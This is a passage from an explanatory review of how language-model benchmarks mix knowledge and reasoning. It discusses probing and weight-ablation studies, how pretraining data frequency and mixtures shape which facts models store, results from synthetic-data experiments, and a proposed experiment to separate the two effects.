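If the separate question has five options, a model that lacks the fact can still guess correctly one time in five. In the example, the model might have known the facts for only 125 of the 140 items and guessed the other 15 correctly. Then k would be about 0.63 and r about 0.88, although the score would still be 60.5%. Asking the model several times to write the fact without options would reduce this error.

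The test works only if someone has correctly identified the knowledge each item requires. A model that can't recall a constant but derives it will seem to have solved the item without the necessary knowledge, so the test is most reliable for facts that can't be derived. It is also more informative about a whole benchmark than about any one item, because a model can know the required fact and still fail for an unrelated reason.

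### Looking inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for differences in how models process knowledge questions and reasoning questions. They classed eight benchmarks as mainly about knowledge and 16 as mainly about reasoning, then measured two quantities in each layer, or processing stage, of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the words in the prompt. It is low when the model concentrates on a few of them.
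- Activation sparsity is the share of the numbers in the model's internal state that are close to zero.

Benchmarks differed in sparsity in the early layers, but the difference had little to do with knowledge. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt considerably changed how the benchmarks ranked by sparsity. The two groups of benchmarks did not differ significantly in early-layer sparsity with or without this ending. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about knowledge and reasoning from early-layer sparsity alone.

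They had more success with probing, in which they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the model's internal state just before it answered. The table shows how far the classifier's best accuracy for Qwen exceeded that of always choosing the most common answer letter.

| Benchmark | Group | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
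| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

For the Llama and OLMo models the researchers tested, the classifier did little better than this baseline on LogiQA and MathQA. One explanation is that a model can retrieve a fact before it writes anything but has to work out a logical or mathematical answer in writing. The contrast remained when they swapped the two groups' prompts, so prompt wording doesn't fully explain it.

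However, BioMixQA and LogiQA are only four points apart for Qwen, and Qwen scores about 95% on SciQ, an easy benchmark. The classifier may mainly detect whether the model can already answer the question. Four benchmarks are too few to tell whether it detects this or the type of question, and the method hasn't been tested for labelling individual items.

The researchers also found that attention entropy fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones. This happened on SciQ as well as on MathQA and LogiQA, so the fluctuation might help predict errors but wouldn't identify which errors came from missing knowledge.

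Wang and colleagues describe all these results as associations. They measured internal states without changing them, so another factor, such as how the options are written, could have caused both the internal pattern and the difference in answers.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, did change the model. They defined ten abilities, including long-term knowledge recall, deductive reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then followed three steps for each ability:

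1. They estimated how much each weight mattered for that ability's questions, by multiplying the weight by the rate at which the model's error changed with it.
2. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero.
3. They ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks and measured how much worse it did.

The Ability Impact Score is the fall in accuracy divided by the original model's lead over guessing. For example, a model that scores 65% on four-option questions has a lead of 40 points over guessing. If its score drops to 61% after the damage, it has lost four of those 40 points, so the impact score is 0.1.

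On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the weights for long-term knowledge gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an impact score of 0.091, and removing those for quantitative reasoning gave 0.060. This difference is weak evidence that school mathematics depends more on remembered facts than on arithmetic. All ten scores for GSM8K lie between 0.044 and 0.091, and Kim and colleagues don't report what happens after removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, so much of the loss could come from general damage to the model.

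Zeroing the weights caused the fall in accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model did worse because it lost the named ability, since the same weights may serve several purposes. The weights may also cover only part of an ability. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has an impact score of only 0.008 for long-term knowledge, although many of its questions need scientific facts. Kim and colleagues used less common facts to find the "long-term knowledge" weights, so removing those weights may have left common science facts intact.

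Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. After the researchers removed the weights for contextual recall, accuracy on an open-ended question set called NQ-Open fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Their formula gives an impact score of about 0.33 for this drop, but their table lists 0.09. They also suggest that some abilities interfere with performance on LogiQA, because removing them raised accuracy. The largest such effect in the table is −0.0098, or less than one percentage point of accuracy.

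A stronger test would remove one fact and leave related facts alone. If the model then failed an item that seemed to need the fact but still solved a similar item that didn't, that would be good evidence that the first item depended on the fact.

### Whether dependence belongs to the item alone

These methods give different results partly because labelling assumes that dependence is a property of the question, while the other methods measure how a particular model responds.

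There is a good case for treating dependence on unstated knowledge as a property of the question. The chlorate problem omits the atomic mass of aluminium whichever model is tested on it. Benchmark developers need to describe their questions before anyone tests a new model on them, and revising the descriptions after every model release would be impractical. A model that has learned the atomic mass also still relies on it, because it would probably fail the problem if it lost that fact and nothing else.

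One argument against having experts label the knowledge a question requires is that solvers can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a solver can recall the Stefan–Boltzmann constant or derive it from other constants. Experts can list the method they would use, but they can't know which methods each model can use.

The effect of effort also differs between models. High effort raised GPT-5's score by 3.0 points on SciReas and 12.2 on SciReas-Pro, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.35 and 2.3. Neither model was used to select the questions. High effort apparently helped Gemini less on many questions that o3-mini or o4-mini solved only with more thinking, although OpenAI's and Google's effort settings aren't equivalent.

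Ability profiles also varied. Kim and colleagues compared them across three models and found an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They regard this as broad agreement, but that is hard to judge without knowing how similar unrelated profiles would be.

The two positions are compatible if one separates what an item omits from how the omission affects a score. An item omits the same facts whichever model answers it, but the effect on the score depends on the model and can also change with the prompt and the thinking budget. If a second model knew the facts for 196 of the 200 items in the invented example, every item would still omit a fact, but a lack of knowledge could explain at most four of that model's failures.

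Benchmark developers could therefore publish the facts each item requires, with a separate set for each way of solving it, and evaluators could test each new model on those facts. An item about the half-life of an exotic isotope might need only one set, while the earlier item about a black surface would need at least three, one for each way of obtaining the constant.

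## How pre-training data decide what a model can fill in

If benchmark developers published the facts that each item requires, evaluators could find out which of these facts a model lacks, but not why it lacks them. Models get most of their facts from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in that collection, such as web pages, code, textbooks and synthetic text (text written by other models).

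*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes small models meant to run on a user's own device. General web text makes up 59.2% of their training data, and the rest is synthetic or comes from sources chosen for particular abilities. The developers trained small models on candidate mixtures, tested the models and adjusted the proportions. When an ability stayed weak, they generated synthetic text for it and kept the text only if the relevant scores rose and the others didn't fall. A mixture can therefore suit particular benchmarks even if it contains none of their questions.

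### How often a fact appears

Models are more likely to know a fact that appears in many pre-training documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

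The document counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained part of it. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, but people who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which is evidence against that explanation.

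Retraining gives better evidence that frequency itself matters. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on the questions that had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either. The second model also had 30% less training, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

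Between ten and 10,000 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by an average of about ten points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the number of documents would add only about three points. This is a crude estimate from an old model, but it suggests that a moderate change in the mixture has a modest effect on facts that both versions of the mixture contain.

Ordinary web collections also tend to cover the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Two models trained mostly on web text will therefore tend to learn the same common facts. Differences in what they learn are more likely to come from specialist sources or from the models' sizes.

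### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on controlled sets of facts to measure how much knowledge they can store. They found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, where one bit records a yes-or-no choice. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimated for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A later estimate, from models trained on random strings, is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

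Common constants take up almost none of a model's storage capacity. Recording an atomic mass to four digits takes about 13 bits, so a table of all 118 elements needs roughly 1,600 bits, or 800 parameters at two bits per parameter. Capacity becomes a constraint for rare facts, such as the half-lives of exotic isotopes, because there are so many of them.

Poor text can also reduce a model's capacity to store useful knowledge. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a study by the company PleIAs and several universities on synthetic text, Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing seven parts junk text with one part useful text cut this capacity by a factor of 20. Starting each document with the name of its source website increased capacity, apparently because models learned which sites were rich in facts.

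*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) studied capacity in current models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that nobody could derive, such as the year an institution opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation.

Newer models were not noticeably more accurate on knowledge questions than older models of the same size. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge had followed the general trend towards more capable small models, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points a year.

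Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which partly explains the close fit with size but doesn't obviously explain the flat trend over time. If that trend is real, a small new model may reason as well as a large old one but lack many of the rare facts stored in it. A closed-book test that depended on those facts would favour the old model.

### More parameters or more text

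With a fixed amount of computing, developers have to choose between a larger model and more training text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best choice is the same for knowledge and for reasoning. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token of text. Their smallest compute budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, would therefore be enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

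Researchers used programming tasks as a stand-in for reasoning, which is hard to define. The best model size for knowledge questions was larger than the best size for predicting general text. The best size for code was smaller than both, which left more of the compute budget for training on text.

At the smallest budget, Roberts and colleagues also varied the mixture, raising the share of code from 11% to over 80% in one series and the share of fact-rich documents from 22% to 85% in another. More text of the relevant kind improved results for that skill and increased the best model size for it. With equal shares of relevant text, knowledge questions still needed more parameters than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the mixture had about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

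Developers usually choose a model's size by how well it predicts a sample of text kept out of training, so the choice of sample could affect what they build. Changing the sample altered the best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. A developer who relied on a sample of code would tend to build a smaller model, with less room for rare facts.

However, code is an imperfect substitute for reasoning. Programmers have to remember function names, and tests with less common programming languages seemed to require larger models. The results may not apply to reasoning about chemistry or law.

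### Where facts and procedures come from

To find out which training documents models rely on, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions. These estimate how an answer would change if training had given slightly more weight to one document. An exact test would require training a new model for every document. The estimate uses rates of change instead:

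influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's error on the document, and f is the log probability it assigns to the answer. The symbol ∇ denotes the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. The influence is positive if fitting the document slightly better would also make the answer more likely.

Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million of their training documents. They used 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line.

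The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger model. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared among these documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Individual documents also usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on mostly different documents.

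This is probably because a page about Everest gives the height of Everest and few other mountains, while a page that shows how to calculate a slope is useful for every slope question. Losing one page from the training data therefore matters more for a fact than for a common procedure.

The evidence is limited because the method relies on several approximations and the researchers examined only a small part of the training text. They also chose mathematical tasks that the models could mostly do, but factual questions that each model got wrong half the time. However, in a separate check on a fine-tuned model, removing the most influential documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, which suggests that the estimates identify documents that affect performance.

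Text that teaches a formula can also teach the reasoning that uses it. The expression √(2gh) is unstated knowledge in a problem about a falling diver, but a page that uses it in a worked solution also demonstrates the reasoning. Adding physics textbooks to a training mixture could therefore raise both k, the chance that a model has the needed knowledge, and r, the chance that it uses that knowledge successfully.

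### Balancing plain facts and worked reasoning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, varied the balance in small artificial worlds. Every fact appeared by itself in the training text, but only some facts also appeared in worked chains of reasoning. They then tested models on chains that needed at least one fact that had appeared only by itself.

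In a world of 32 people and 32 relationships, models trained on a mix of plain facts and worked chains of reasoning did better than models trained on either alone. The best accuracy fell when the researchers left more facts out of the chains. A model may therefore be worse at using a fact it saw in training if no training example showed that fact in use.

Surprisingly, longer chains called for a larger share of plain facts. For a simplified model, Huang and colleagues derived the best weight for plain facts, β, when chains have L steps and a fraction q of the facts never appears in them:

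β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

If half of the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight is 0.50 for two-step chains and about 0.58 for four-step chains. Long worked examples use more of the training budget, so the model sees fewer separate facts.

The researchers also trained models with 150 million parameters on different mixes of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 1.785 with web pages alone, 1.608 when solutions made up 20% of the text, 1.768 when they made up half, and 7.513 with solutions alone. The last error is probably so high because that model saw the same 277 million tokens about 36 times.

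### Synthetic text against Wikipedia, PDFs and the web

*It's All Training* introduces SYNTH, a collection of nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning generated from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. It compares identical 600-million-parameter models trained separately on SYNTH, English Wikipedia and educational PDFs. The SYNTH model led by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11–14 points on open-ended ones.

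It is hard to say how much of this lead came from knowledge or reasoning. SYNTH includes questions in test formats, while the other two models needed extra training before they could give valid multiple-choice answers. Even then, they scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so their scores may be a poor measure of the knowledge they had stored.

Removing the reasoning traces from SYNTH gives a cleaner comparison because the questions and answers stayed the same. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, at 41.8% against 42.2%, but open-ended accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. The losses were largest on tests of truthfulness (9.1 points) and nuclear science (10.0 points), while factual recall fell by only 0.5 points on average. This pattern would be expected if the traces mainly improved the use of facts. However, the total amount of text stayed the same, so the model without traces probably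 saw each answer more often, which may have protected its recall.

The source articles had a much clearer effect on knowledge. The team compared a larger SYNTH model with OLMoE, a model trained on web text, on what they knew about Wikipedia subjects. Both models use about a billion parameters at a time. On subjects from SYNTH's source articles, the articles supported 46% of the SYNTH model's statements and 33% of OLMoE's. On 600 subjects from outside those articles, the SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time and OLMoE 7%. When they answered, 62% of the SYNTH model's checkable statements were correct, compared with 81% of OLMoE's. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the SYNTH model is larger in total, but which model seemed more knowledgeable clearly depended on the subjects.

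SYNTH did less well in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), where Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from various sources. Over 12 benchmarks, models trained on SYNTH averaged 10.0 and those trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, averaged 13.8. The SYNTH team's comparison used different models, training lengths and tests, so neither result gives a general ranking of the two kinds of text.

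Niklaus and colleagues also had small models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions or maths problems. For all four formats, mixing the rewritten text with ordinary web text worked better than using the rewritten text alone. For tutorials, the average score was 14.3 with the mixture and 12.3 without web text.

Rewriting the training text helped with some skills and hurt others. Training on text rewritten as tables raised scores by 18.7 points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model reads, but lowered them from 9.3 to 7.7 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The researchers point out that the SQuAD gain may come partly from similarity between the training text and the test. The gain doesn't show that models remembered more facts.

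### Reasoning text in pre-training

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pre-trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only a general collection of web text, mathematics and code. For another, 20% of the text consisted of questions with worked answers. After the same further training, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Without worked answers in pre-training | With worked answers in pre-training |
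|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3% | 45.2% |
| MATH-500 | 72.1% | 87.1% |
| MMLU | 41.1% | 72.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.7% | 56.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.2% | 31.7% |

Most of the 32-point gap on MMLU probably reflects how well the models learned from their further training, or how they responded to the test format, rather than a large difference in the facts they learned in pre-training. Just after pre-training, the second model led by only about seven points on the average of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. After both models received the same further training, it led by 26. The worked answers also covered science and general subjects, so they may have added facts as well as reasoning.

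Developers already follow this approach. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) report cites these findings as a reason for including reasoning text in pre-training.

### Training on fictional worlds

Training on invented facts could improve reasoning without adding useful knowledge. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Kabra, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers. One training set had 10,000 questions about fictional people from PhantomWiki, and the prompt included articles on everyone in that fictional world.

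The models, which had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then did better on questions about real people and places. The F1 score of the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. Training the models to imitate written solutions improved their results in the fictional worlds but not on the real questions.

The PhantomWiki training can't have taught facts about the real world, so the gains must have come from other skills, such as finding and combining information. But the real-world questions came with the necessary passages, mixed with irrelevant ones, so the experiment gives a knowledge-supplied score. A model trained this way might improve much less on a closed-book test if it lacked the facts.

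### Ten questions out of 198

A small change in a score can suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. In *More Data or Better Data?*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Math-Cosmo, a dataset of mathematics books that a language model had rewritten with added explanations. They compared a model trained on an established mixture with one whose training text was 20% Math-Cosmo.

The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 1.7 points, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, fell from 31.8% to 26.8%. These changes are weak evidence that the mathematics improved reasoning and displaced scientific facts, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and the model's correct answers fell only from 63 to 53.

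Blind guessing would score about 50. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points, so a fall of this size could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report no significance tests. The other results don't show a general loss of knowledge either, since MMLU fell by 0.4 points and MMLU-Pro rose by 1.1.

Other datasets in the study raised or lowered the GPQA score. One collection of mathematical web pages raised GPQA by 8.6 points and lowered MATH by 3.7. A large set of worked solutions raised MATH by 9.0 points and lowered GPQA by 2.0, a difference of four questions.

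### What to expect from two equally good reasoners

Suppose models A and B are the same size and reason equally well, but A's pre-training data had more chemistry and B's had more biology. Both have r = 0.9, and neither can answer correctly by luck.

| Items | A's k | B's k | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common constants | 0.99 | 0.99 | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Specialist chemistry | 0.85 | 0.65 | 76.5% | 58.5% |
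| Specialist biology | 0.60 | 0.80 | 54.0% | 72.0% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of chemistry and biology items, both models would score about 65%. With three chemistry items for every biology item, model A would lead 71% to 62%. If the prompts supplied the necessary facts, both models would score 90% on either benchmark.

The differences in k here are larger than a modest change in the pre-training mixture would produce. If doubling the number of relevant documents adds three points to k, scores on items that need one fact would differ by less than three points. They could differ much more if one mixture left out an important source.

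Changing the mixture would probably change r as well. Suppose a developer replaces some factual text with worked solutions, so that r rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and k falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The closed-book score falls from 64% to about 62%, even though the knowledge-supplied score rises from 80% to 88%. If each item needs three facts and the model knows each one independently with probability k, the closed-book score falls from 41% to 30%.

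### An experiment that would test this directly

The most direct test would vary both the data mixture and whether the model is given the background knowledge it needs. Researchers would train identical models on two mixtures of equal size, one with more plain facts and one with more worked reasoning. They would train several copies on each mixture from different random starting points. Both mixtures would include invented facts, such as the atomic mass of veltrium, in a known number of documents.

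Every model would then answer the same items with no added text, with the needed facts, and with irrelevant facts of similar length. If lucky answers are impossible and supplied facts raise k to 1 without changing r, the formula predicts these leads for model A over model B:

| What the mixture changes | A's lead without the facts | A's lead with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge | r(k_A − k_B) | 0 |
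| Only reasoning | k(r_A − r_B) | r_A − r_B |
| Both | k_A·r_A − k_B·r_B | r_A − r_B |

The researchers could also state all the invented facts plainly but use only some of them in worked solutions. This would test whether a model can fail to use a fact it has stored but succeed when the same fact is in the prompt.

The test would need many more questions than GPQA Diamond has. Detecting a three-point gap between scores near 50% takes about 4,400 questions by the usual statistical standards, if the two models' answers are independent. Comparing the models question by question could reduce that number.

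Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the pre-training data and tests the models both with and without the facts in the prompt. Huang and colleagues came closest. They varied the proportions of plain facts and worked reasoning but didn't test the models with the facts in the prompt. Kabra and colleagues always supplied the facts. The KRUX researchers combined supplied facts with different kinds of fine-tuning but didn't vary the pre-training.

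A small version of this experiment should be feasible, because the added prompts require more testing but no more training. The SYNTH team has already trained matching models with and without reasoning traces, and could test both with the necessary facts in the prompt.

The results might not apply to much larger models, partly because longer training runs can repeat the same data more often. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines this problem in small mixture experiments. Suppose an encyclopaedia of 100 million tokens makes up 10% of a mixture. A training run of one billion tokens uses it once, but a run of 100 billion tokens uses it 100 times. For a small experiment to predict the larger run, researchers would need to shrink the encyclopaedia too, so that each article repeats about as often in both runs.
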